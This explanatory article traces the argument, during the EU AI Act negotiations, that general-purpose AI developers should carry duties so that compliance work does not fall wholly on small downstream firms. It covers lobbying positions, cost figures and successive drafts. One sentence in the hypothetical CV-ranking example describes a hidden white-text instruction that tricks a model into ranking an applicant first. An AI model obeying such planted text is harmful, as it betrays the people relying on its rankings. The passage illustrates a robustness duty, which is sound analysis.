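# The SME burden-shifting argument for regulating general-purpose AI providers in the EU AI Act

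## What is the argument, and what in the AI Act gave rise to it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated the text until the end of 2023. One long dispute was over general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Lawmakers had to decide whether its developers should have duties under the Act, or only the companies that turn it into a product with a particular use.

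The SME burden-shifting argument holds that developers of general-purpose AI should have duties under the AI Act, because exempting them would shift all the compliance work to downstream companies that are less able to do it. Many of these companies are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, made the argument in early 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, took it up that March, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, followed later that year. Model developers and trade associations answered that duties on developers would hurt the same small firms.

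### How the 2021 proposal assigned duties

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces the proposal's central concept, "intended purpose", to that body of law. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If the intended purpose was on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, the system counted as high-risk. Its provider then had to meet technical requirements, run a quality management system and put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements before sale.

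This works well for software with one maker and one use. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, objected that the draft rested on a "linear view" in which one entity places a system on the market and is responsible for it. They described seven ways companies share the work of making an AI product. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* calls the proposal a poor fit for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, because customers can adapt one model to many uses, each with its own risks.

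General-purpose AI was absent from the Commission's proposal, as Mozilla (2022) pointed out. A developer that sold access to a language model without naming a high-risk use would therefore have had none of the high-risk duties. A company that adapted the model to such a use and sold the result would have become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of those duties. A recital called on suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that had to comply, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, added a separate article on general-purpose systems to a compromise text. By March 2022, the draft would have exempted general-purpose systems altogether, according to Jones (2022) in the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*.

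ALLAI and FLI wrote of the burden on "downstream users", a term that can mislead because in the 2021 draft a "user" was an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Most of the companies they had in mind sell their own products, which made them providers, with much heavier duties than users.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements, whoever made its parts.
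2. If the developer of the underlying model has no duties, the company that builds the product carries all of them.
3. Many of these companies are European SMEs, and they rely on a handful of models from large foreign developers.
4. Such a company cannot meet some of the duties at all and cannot afford others.
5. The developer has the access to meet those duties and the money to pay for them.

Exempting the developer therefore adds to the load on small European companies, and regulating the developer lightens it.

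The first two premises follow from the text of the proposal, but only for high-risk products. A small firm selling a tool that drafts advertising copy had very few duties under the 2021 draft, so there was little burden to shift onto it. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how many SMEs build high-risk products on general-purpose models. FLI and DIGITAL SME both wrote of potentially hundreds of companies building on such models, but neither gave a count or said what share of the products would be high-risk.

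The third premise was easier to defend in 2022. *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, describes how start-ups without the means to train large models rent access to them from a few firms, all based outside Europe. The Alliance represents a network of 45,000 companies in information and communications technology.

The fullest support for the fifth premise came a year later, from ALLAI's president. In *General Purpose AI*, Muller (2023) went through the high-risk requirements one by one and concluded that a developer who didn't know the final use would struggle with only a few elements, and that only the developer could meet some of the requirements. Her assessment relies on another concept from product safety law, "reasonably foreseeable use". Under this approach, a developer need not know every use its customers will find. If it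 can foresee that some will use the model for hiring or in hospitals, the model itself counts as high-risk. Muller accepted that a model would then have to meet the high-risk requirements even when a customer used it for something harmless. She left open whether the requirements were achievable at all, but wrote that if they were not, the system would fail to comply no matter who was responsible.

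Premise 4 combines two claims that call for different remedies. DIGITAL SME distinguished them, saying the duties would be "at best" too expensive for small firms and "at worst" impossible for them to meet. ALLAI wrote more cautiously that compliance might be too burdensome or "perhaps even technically impossible". If the problem is cost, public money or simpler procedures could solve it without any duty on the developer. But a subsidy would not let a small firm see training data that another company keeps secret. In that case the developer has to act, though it might only need to share information or run certain tests, rather than take on all the duties of a provider.

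ALLAI added a third point, that even if the developer is willing to help with compliance, the downstream company depends entirely on that goodwill. The downstream company also carries full responsibility for damage that the model causes, without suitable means of seeking redress from the developer. Science Times' *Artificial Intelligence Act in Europe Have Fails to Consider Powerful AI Systems* (2022) reports that FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, compared this at the European Parliament to an aircraft company that buys an engine, may not look inside it, and alone is liable if the plane crashes. Muller later connected the point to the AI Liability Directive, then a proposal, under which a breach of the AI Act would have helped a claimant to prove causation. A developer outside the Act would have escaped that rule too.

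This part of the argument holds even if the model provider cooperates fully, because a firm that receives every document it asks for is still responsible for a component it did not make. ALLAI expected this to discourage companies from using general-purpose AI and to concentrate innovation further among the model developers, but it offered no data for either forecast.

### From ALLAI to the small firms' association

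The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been lobbying on the Act since its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August 2021. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, summarised the paper's demand as a risk assessment of the whole system instead of a classification by a single use. In his example, an AI that grades students would fall under the proposed Act, while the same AI making biased recommendations in teaching materials would not. The passages reproduced in the reading note *Brakel2021FLIPosition* give the reason for this demand, which is that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. SMEs come up in connection with regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the Act provides for, which FLI wanted to open to small firms from outside the Union. Neither the newsletter nor the reading note mentions compliance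 work moving from developers to small companies. FLI seems to have objected to classifying systems by a single use in 2021 and to have taken the burden argument from ALLAI the next year.

ALLAI's paper was the first in a series on the proposal. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth* argues in its summary that the various exclusions from the Act's scope, including that of general-purpose AI, weakened its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The effect on small firms was one of several reasons for covering developers of general-purpose AI.

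Legislators heard the argument at a European Parliament hearing on the Act on 21 March 2022. The minutes (European Parliament, 2022) list Muller, Tegmark, Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as speakers. Jones reports that Tegmark warned the exemption would shift liability from American or Chinese developers onto the European companies that apply their systems. Muller compared AI models to chemicals, whose makers are responsible even though they may not know what buyers will do with them. She did not object to the duties themselves. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* quotes her telling the hearing that as an SME she would be happy with the Act, because it amounts to a step-by-step playbook.

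The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its proposed amendments, *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, in March 2022. They include the SME argument, credited to ALLAI, as part of the justification for one proposed article. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published that May, begins its answer to the question of why general-purpose AI needs regulation at all with this argument. It also makes the economic claim more specific, saying that the Act might cut SMEs off from the most advanced systems and put Europe at a disadvantage to the US and China.

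In October, FLI and ten civil society organisations sent an open letter calling for developers and deployers to share responsibility according to their control, resources and capabilities (excerpted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). The argument about small firms had become one case of this general principle. Mozilla made a similar call in November and warned against placing the full burden on those who publish open-source models.

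DIGITAL SME's statement is undated, but its references to events of summer 2022 place it after July. It cites neither ALLAI nor FLI. DIGITAL SME asked that developers carry "a fair share of the burden" and make their systems conform to European requirements as far as possible before selling them. The source mattered as much as the content, because DIGITAL SME is an association of the companies on whose behalf ALLAI and FLI had been speaking. It also accused large technology companies of using shell organisations to pose as representatives of start-ups.

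### What FLI asked for

FLI proposed a definition of general-purpose AI and three new articles, in nearly the same words in March and May.

Under Article 4a, the developer would have to meet the draft's Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give safety information to downstream companies, keep checking for new risks and register the system in an EU database.

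Article 4b required a conformity assessment before the system went on sale, involving a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such checks. The 2021 draft let the provider of a recruitment tool carry out the assessment itself, so FLI wanted a stricter check on the model than the draft required for the high-risk product built on it. FLI wrote that an outside assessment would guarantee that the systems were accurate and robust. That overstates what a review of documents and quality management can establish, and it is hard to reconcile with FLI's own remark that these systems often surprise their developers.

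Article 4c dealt with companies that adapt or rebrand a system. FLI's explanation clearly states that the original developer and the adapting company could both be providers, but the article's wording is less clear. One sentence makes the adapting company "one of the providers", and the next makes the developer the provider "unless" the conditions for adaptation apply. This could be read as freeing the developer from a provider's duties just when a small firm builds on its model. Kris Shrishak and FLI's Risto Uuk took a different position in an opinion article that same May. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) quotes them as saying that companies using these systems for specific applications should count as users only. The small firm would then lose most of its duties, rather than share them with the developer as under Article 4c.

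### A ten-person firm and five duties

A hypothetical company with ten staff sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The tool uses a large language model that runs on its developer's servers, sending it text and receiving answers through a connection called an API. Under the 2021 draft, the tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the list of sensitive uses, and the company is its provider.

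*Risk management (Article 9).* The company can identify on its own what may go wrong when the tool ranks people. The tool might mark candidates down for career breaks, or a recruiter might reject everyone below tenth place unread. The company can test for such faults and design around them. It needs the developer to disclose the model's known weaknesses and give notice of updates that could suddenly alter the rankings. It cannot vouch for how the developer managed risks during training, which DIGITAL SME lists as one of the tasks that are impossible.

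*Training data (Article 10).* The firm controls the CVs it collects for testing or fine-tuning (further training the model on its own examples), and it can check whether they represent the applicants its clients will see. The developer could tell the firm about gaps in the original data, such as having few CVs in Estonian, but an API customer cannot inspect or correct that data itself. The developer would also struggle to comply, because the draft required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which is hard to imagine for text gathered from across the web. Part of the small firm's apparent disadvantage therefore came from a requirement that perhaps nobody could meet.

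*Technical documentation (Article 11).* The firm can describe its own software, its instructions to the model and its test results, but a full account of how the model was made must come from the developer. The problem may be smaller than DIGITAL SME suggested, since the draft's annex on documentation covered third-party pre-trained systems and required the provider to describe how it had used, integrated or modified them, which a ten-person firm can do. It was uncertain whether an authority would accept that description without information about the model's training.

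*Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).* The firm is responsible for measuring how well the rankings match those of experienced recruiters and for securing its servers. But an applicant might hide an instruction in white text in their CV to make the model rank them first. The firm can filter for known tricks of this kind, but it needs the developer's help to learn which attacks the model resists, and it cannot retrain the model to resist the rest.

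*Quality management (Article 17).* The difficulty here is mostly staff time. The firm can write the procedures for design, testing and complaints, and the draft allowed for the size of the organisation, but in a company of ten someone has to take time away from the product to do it. The firm could keep the developer's certificates on file if the developer cooperated, but it cannot guarantee the quality system of a company many thousand times its size.

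The slogan therefore overstates what is impossible for the firm. It can do a good part of the work under each of the five articles, but it cannot do the work that concerns the inside of the model alone. Muller found the same pattern in the requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight, where some technical features have to be built into the model from the start.

### One assessment or hundreds

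The argument also has an economic side, which applies even if smaller companies could assess the models themselves. Russell told the Parliament that it makes sense to assess accuracy and fairness at the source, the large vendor, rather than at many small European integrators. FLI gave the same reason for Article 4b, arguing that one assessment of the model would lower the burden for the hundreds of companies building on it.

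In an example with invented figures, 300 small firms each build a high-risk product on the same model. Each firm spends €20,000 checking the model and €30,000 checking its own use of it, or €15 million in total. If the developer instead checks the model once, more thoroughly, for €500,000, the firms still spend €30,000 each, or €9 million together, and the total falls to €9.5 million. Even if the developer recovers the full €500,000 through higher prices, that adds less than €1,700 per firm.

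In general the saving is *N* × *c* − *C*, where *N* is the number of firms, *c* is what each would have spent on checking the model, and *C* is the cost of the single assessment. With these figures, the saving is zero at 25 firms. If only 20 of the model's customers sell high-risk products, the upstream assessment costs €100,000 more than it saves, so it matters that the number of such companies is missing.

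The €30,000 drops out of the formula because an upstream check does not reduce it. Checking upstream saves work only when the check is common to all uses, such as one on the model's security, the origin of its data or a bias that appears whatever the task. FLI's example was a model with an anti-Muslim bias, which could affect news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. Finding such a flaw once is better than finding it 300 times, but each hiring tool still has to be tested separately for whether it ranks Muslim applicants fairly for a particular job. At the same hearing, Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi asked for downstream duties as well, including a fundamental rights assessment by deployers before each use. If the ten-person firm fine-tunes the model on its own CVs, some of the developer's results may no longer apply, and the firm has to repeat those checks at its own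 expense.

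## How did model developers, trade associations and governments answer it?

The answers changed as the draft Act changed. During 2022, the Council was considering high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems, and companies argued that a developer could not meet them. In June 2023, Parliament proposed a shorter list of duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b. The dispute then turned to contracts, codes of conduct and whether Europe's own model developers would survive.

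### Risk lies in the use

France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed lighter requirements for general-purpose systems than for high-risk ones and relied on developers to do their own checks. Google responded in July with a paper to the Commission that called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", according to TIME's *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*. On this view, a language model harms no job applicant until someone uses it to screen applications, and that user knows the job, the applicants and the staff who supervise the tool. Google added that general-purpose systems would find the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which published *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, obtained the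 paper through a freedom of information request.

Microsoft made the same argument to the Czech government, which chaired the Council from July. A letter to the Czech presidency argued that nobody can comply with any high-risk requirement without knowing a tool's purpose, and that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the letter as Microsoft's own, while TIME describes a letter from an industry group that Microsoft co-signed. In September the software association BSA (2022) led ten associations in asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act, because including it would put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI". The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) similarly warned that suppliers may have "limited visibility" of how customers later use a system, and asked that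 each provider's duties reflect its control over that use.

Google also complained of burden-shifting, telling the Commission that the French draft "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google was comparing the draft with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which gave the developer no duties, while ALLAI and FLI started from the high-risk requirements, which somebody has to meet. Whether a draft "shifts" a burden depends on the starting point, so calling it a shift doesn't settle who should carry the burden. "Completely" was also an exaggeration, at least for the French text of June 2022, which exempted any developer that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions.

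OpenAI examined that exemption in a white paper of September 2022. The company wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers could put it to high-risk uses. Under the French text, a developer that excluded such uses still did not qualify for the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to think that customers might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not studying misuse, since those that studied it would find such reasons. It proposed exempting a developer that excludes high-risk uses, periodically assesses the possibility of misuse and takes reasonable measures against it.

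The objection to the wording was sound. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the paper as a whole amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". His criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI's text would have made the assessments and safeguards legal conditions, though it named no outside body to check them and left "reasonable" undefined. OpenAI replied to Perrigo that policymakers had asked for an overview of its approach and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools.

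The white paper also weakens the claim that developers cannot see what their customers do. OpenAI explained that selling GPT-3 through an API let it review sign-ups and detect repeated abuse. It would not support a customer who used the model to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who used it to draft job advertisements. A developer that can make this distinction knows a good deal about how its customers use the model, and much more than a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download.

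OpenAI's policy would probably have ruled out the hypothetical ten-person firm's CV-ranking tool. If developers can avoid duties by excluding high-risk uses, they all have a reason to do so, and small firms that want to build high-risk products lose their supplier. Mozilla criticised the Council's draft because it let a developer avoid duties this way by adding a line to its instructions. In September 2023, about fifteen associations, including BSA, still wanted the Act to let developers prohibit high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

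Mozilla partly accepted the industry's case. In its example, company A fine-tunes company B's model to summarise applicants' writing samples. Like the ten-person firm, A has trouble documenting the model, but B cannot test for a use it does not know about and does not see A's fine-tuning data. Mozilla concluded that B should meet every requirement it can, undergo a conformity assessment and give A the information it needs to meet the rest. A should test the tool in realistic conditions and organise human oversight.

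The industry's argument is therefore a sound objection to applying all the high-risk requirements to every model developer. It also shows a real drawback of Muller's approach, which would extend those requirements to harmless uses. It is not a sound objection to duties that concern only the model, such as describing the training data or testing resistance to attacks, because the developer can perform these without knowing who its customers are.

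BSA's warning about open-source development needs a separate answer, since a volunteer project has neither customers nor a compliance budget. Mozilla proposed exempting non-commercial open-source models from the developer's duties if the information that firms using them need for compliance is public. Small firms would then have access to that information, but they would still have to pay for the checks.

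### The developer's commercial interest

In *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2022), Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its free copyright licences, called requirements on developers unnecessary. It argued that a developer that wants to sell to makers of high-risk products has to help them comply, or they will buy elsewhere. If legislators wanted rules anyway, it asked them to focus on cooperation between developers and the customers with whom they have an ongoing relationship.

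The argument applies only to developers that want the high-risk market, and OpenAI was turning away part of it. If a developer does want those customers, the incentive should show in what it discloses. The nearest thing to a test is a Stanford University study, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), published the day after Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The team found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text and selected the 12 it could judge from public information. It scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and the whole team settled the differences.

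BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. The lowest scores were 7 for Anthropic and 5 for the German company Aleph Alpha, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Most providers did badly on copyrighted training data, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The draft required providers to explain why they had left particular risks unmitigated, and none did.

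These scores are weaker evidence against Creative Commons' position than they look. Bommasani and colleagues measured public disclosure, and a developer may give paying customers documents that it does not publish. Some of the requirements, such as reporting emissions, would not help a firm document a recruitment tool. The draft was also not yet law. Companies that sold access to closed models did better on the deployment requirements, which include documentation for downstream developers, roughly as one would expect if they had a commercial incentive to provide it. PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12 points in that category.

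The pattern was different for data and computing power. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, earned 19 of 20 points there, while OpenAI withheld details of the data and training from its GPT-4 report, citing competition as one reason. So developers seem to have had good reason to explain how to use a model but hide how they made it, and a small firm cannot produce that hidden information for itself. Bommasani and colleagues judged disclosure feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gives 42 points, but no single provider had achieved that, and the 10 requirements they left out include some of the most demanding.

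### Information-sharing and contracts

In November 2023, digital industry associations from across Europe signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), asking for rules on information-sharing and compliance support in place of duties aimed at particular kinds of model. Under their proposal, the Act would let companies "allocate responsibilities among them". This has some merit, because a maker of hospital software and its model supplier know better than a legislature which of them should run a given test, and they can revise the arrangement when the model changes. Harmless uses would also avoid duties that make no sense for them.

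Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the June scoring, objected that model providers "often wield asymmetric bargaining power to shape contracts". A ten-person company usually accepts a large supplier's standard terms or goes without the model. Even a good contract leaves the firm responsible as the provider, and at most lets it recover its losses from the developer afterwards.

Four days after DIGITALEUROPE's statement, six technology associations went further in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They still opposed the planned rules for foundation models, but they wanted the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for developers to share necessary information about a model's capabilities and limitations. One of the six, BSA, had led the call fourteen months earlier to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. By asking for a formal mechanism, the associations conceded ALLAI's point that a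 small firm should not have to depend on its supplier's goodwill.

In 2022 the U.S. Government recommended deleting the Council's provisions on cooperation to the extent that they forced developers to reveal trade secrets, and it wanted developers compensated for any disclosure. Excluding trade secrets may keep customers from getting the description of the training data, and making customers pay for information brings back the problem of cost.

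Stanford CRFM proposed mandatory public disclosure for all commercial models and stricter duties for those with a large impact on society. It asked developers who complained about costs to name the expensive items, and it gave its own informal estimate for each item in a proposed transparency report. It rated 13 of the 16 items "minimal cost" and three "some cost": the data sources, the data summary, and the risks with their mitigations. Two of those three concern training data, where small firms most need the developer's help. The estimate leaves out the cost of lawyers, and the centre acknowledged that it might be inaccurate.

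### Europe's own developers

The most politically effective objection was that rules meant for Google and OpenAI would crush their European competitors. Compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for a start-up to bear than for a large company. If European developers gave up, small firms would have fewer suppliers and depend even more on American companies, which FLI and DIGITAL SME had already complained about.

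In France the case centred on Mistral AI, which was founded in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that Parliament's provisions amounted to a ban on European large language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for those who develop or use foundation models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which gives these details, also quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group. He doubted that a company of eighteen people could compete with the technology giants and thought "European applications built on top of American foundation models" far more likely. If he was right, most European small firms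 stood to gain more from duties on developers than from an exemption.

That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that foundation model companies regulate themselves. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) describes the plan as based on company pledges and codes of conduct. The plan also provided for model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model and its limits. Stanford CRFM called the proposal "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, while FLI described it as exempting the models entirely.

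In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rejected the claim that no other product is regulated below the level of the finished system, because companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models and treat them as products. It argued that companies can ignore or abandon codes of conduct, and that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the code on disinformation. It added that model cards had existed since 2019 and relied on the developer's own judgement. FLI also argued that flaws in a model would spread through many applications if the burden fell on downstream companies, and cited DIGITAL SME in support.

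This is a good answer to the proposed remedy, because customers cannot rely on a code that a developer may leave. But FLI said little about the worry behind the paper, except that existing proposals balanced innovation and safety. It did not estimate what the duties proposed by Parliament would cost Mistral or explain how a company of that size would meet them.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published days before the negotiators met on 6 December, welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop foundation models. The alliance wanted only providers of very large, dominant models to have duties, including a third-party conformity assessment. Taking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, as a model, it wanted to identify them by computing power, number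 of end users and number of business users.

Market power is a sensible basis for a rule about burden-shifting, since small customers cannot bargain with a dominant supplier. DIGITAL SME's plan also places the duties on the suppliers whose assessments would each serve the most companies. But a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a small European model needs the same information about training data as one that builds on GPT-4, and under the plan only the second firm's supplier would be regulated. Aleph Alpha, which had the lowest score in the Stanford assessment, might well have fallen below the thresholds. The plan would have protected small developers partly by leaving their small customers with less protection.

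The large companies objected to how models would be measured. Google (2023) argued in an October paper that any extra tier should depend on a model's performance in tests, "not compute, user number or training data", and that voluntary codes should settle the details. DIGITALEUROPE said nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". That was a fair complaint about those labels, but DIGITAL SME's criteria were easier to apply. Stanford CRFM pointed out that every provider should know how many customers pay for its model.

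### What the cost figures measure

Both sides cited costs, but often different ones. DIGITALEUROPE warned that an SME with 50 employees could face compliance costs of "well over €300,000" to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. It attributed the figure to Commission data but did not give the calculation in its statement.

Other estimates are in the same range or higher. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Benjamin Mueller put the cost at up to €400,000 for a typical SME that deploys a high-risk system. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated the cost in 2024 at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that for a high-risk system, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Both figures are explicitly for high-risk systems, a condition that DIGITALEUROPE's sentence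 omits.

The company that sells or uses the product bears all three costs. DIGITALEUROPE cited its figure of €300,000 for an SME when it argued for limiting the rules on foundation models, but relieving the developer would not reduce that cost. The figure fits ALLAI's argument at least as well, because it shows how heavy the downstream burden could be, though not how much of it a duty on the developer could remove.

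*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, calculated developers' cost of meeting Article 28b as a percentage of the total investment in each model. This is a reasonable test of whether the costs were "disproportionate", as the 150 companies had written. A hypothetical compliance bill of €1 million would have taken just under 1% of Mistral's first €105 million in funding. For a company of eighteen people, though, the time of two or three engineers may matter more than the money. A percentage also hides that a fixed cost takes a larger share of the investment in a cheap model than in an expensive one.

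It was just as uncertain how many small firms would face the high-risk costs at all. European DIGITAL SME Alliance wrote that "up to 58%" of AI systems could count as high-risk under the original definition, citing only "researchers". Corporate Europe Observatory gives an estimate of 10 to 15% for the Commission's proposal. If products built on general-purpose models resemble AI systems in general, the burden-shifting argument would apply to most companies that build them at 58%, but to a small minority at 10%. However, 58% is an upper limit, and DIGITAL SME used it for a different purpose, to ask for a narrower definition of high-risk.

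### Who spoke for small firms?

BSA said that including general-purpose AI would hurt developers and users "large and small". Sebastiano Toffaletti, DIGITAL SME's secretary general, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had asked some small firms in DIGITAL SME's network to sign BSA's 2022 letter. DIGITAL SME advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for SMEs or start-ups.

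Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that it was serving their interests. The network answered that its sponsors have no voting rights and that it consults its member associations on all its positions. It also pointed out that the proposed duties would cover many European start-ups as well as the large companies.

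SME Connect, another network with large technology companies among its supporters, faced a similar accusation. Three members of the European Parliament complained to its president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing legislators, though their complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Axel Voss, a conservative member who worked on the AI Act, replied that SME Connect only brings companies together for discussion and takes no position of its own. Corporate Europe Observatory had found no public follow-up to the complaint by February 2023.

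The sponsorship is a reason for caution about Allied for Startups, but it does not prove that the sponsors dictated its view. The network continued to side with the larger associations. In a joint statement published by EuroISPA (2025), it joined BSA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association in criticising the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. It has also rejected claims in later reports by Corporate Europe Observatory (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*). Corporate Europe Observatory itself campaigns against corporate influence on EU law.

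The two associations could also disagree without either being a front, because start-ups sell different things. The new duties would add costs for a start-up that trains a general-purpose model, but could save work for one that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model. DIGITAL SME seems to have recognised this by the end of 2023, when it asked for duties on dominant developers and relief for small ones.

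## What did the argument change in the text of the Act?

The Council's draft at the end of 2021 gave developers of general-purpose AI no duties. The final Act requires them to document their models and inform the companies that build on them, and it adds safety duties for the most capable models. A small firm that sells a high-risk product gained a right to information, but it still has all the duties of a provider for that product.

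### The Council's drafts

Slovenia circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) on 29 November. It changed the definition of intended purpose to state that general-purpose systems have none. Under a new Article 52a, selling such a system did not by itself bring it under the Act. As under the Commission's proposal, the company that turned it into a high-risk product became the provider. ALLAI and FLI attacked this exemption in early 2022.

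France deleted Article 52a in May 2022. In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), Articles 4a to 4c covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Its developer had to meet the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, accuracy and robustness, and most of those on instructions for use. The developer would check its own compliance and give downstream providers the information they needed, though it could protect its trade secrets. Downstream providers kept their own duties, so both companies were responsible for much of the work. The French list of requirements left out logging and human oversight, although, as Muller later pointed out, both depend partly on features built into the model.

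Ministers adopted the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) on 6 December 2022. It extended the list to all the high-risk requirements, but suspended them until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in an implementing act, a detailed rule that the member states help to approve. The Commission had up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do this and could take technical feasibility into account. The text left unclear how much work developers would end up doing. The duty to share information with downstream providers did not have to wait for the implementing act.

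Both drafts also exempted small developers. Article 55a(3) of the French text exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from everything in Article 4b. The December version limited this to firms without "partner" or "linked" enterprises, which broadly means firms with no ownership ties of 25% or more to another company. Depending on its shareholders, an eighteen-person company like Mistral could have qualified. The Council had therefore largely addressed the complaint about Europe's start-ups before Mistral existed. But the duty to inform customers was also in Article 4b, so exempt developers would not have had to inform theirs. A small firm building on a small developer's model would have been no better off than under the Slovenian draft.

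### Article 4c and FLI's objection

Article 4c contained the exemption that OpenAI's white paper examined. It released developers of any size from everything in Article 4b if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. They had to make the exclusion in good faith and act on any misuse they learned of.

By selling its CV-ranking tool, the hypothetical ten-person firm would have broken its supplier's terms. Under this article, it would also have had all the duties of a provider and no right to information from the developer.

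In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) used their *FLI Position Paper* to ask the trilogue negotiators to delete the clause. They wrote that it would let large companies evade their responsibilities, "leaving less well-resourced SMEs downstream with all the compliance burden". They were right that this would happen whenever the exemption applied. But they went too far in claiming that a developer could use the exemption while "fully aware" of a significant risk, because a developer that expected misuse did not qualify. The clause's practical weakness was that an authority would have had to prove what the developer had reason to expect.

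Brakel and Uuk accepted that downstream companies are best placed to organise human oversight, keep logs and test a system for a particular use. They wanted the developers' duties set out in the Act itself, since an implementing act would delay them further. They also proposed "know your customer" checks, in which a developer would ask customers how they planned to use the model, monitor whether they kept to those plans, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. They presented these checks as a relief for downstream companies, "the overwhelming majority of which will be SMEs". The checks could have had the opposite effect for the ten-person firm, since a developer that had ruled out use of its model for recruitment would soon have discovered the firm's tool and cut off access.

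### Parliament's three articles

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024). Under Article 28, a company that turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one became its provider in place of the original provider. The original provider had to give the new one technical documentation, technical access and other help. This also applied to the developer of a foundation model that another company integrated directly into a high-risk system. Parliament included no exception for developers that ruled out high-risk uses.

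Article 28b gave foundation model developers duties of their own, whatever their size and whether or not the model was open-source. They had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data for bias, test the model, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. They also had to write documentation and instructions that would let downstream providers comply with the Act. Parliament mentioned using independent experts only as one suitable way to assess a model, and did not require the outside conformity assessment that FLI wanted.

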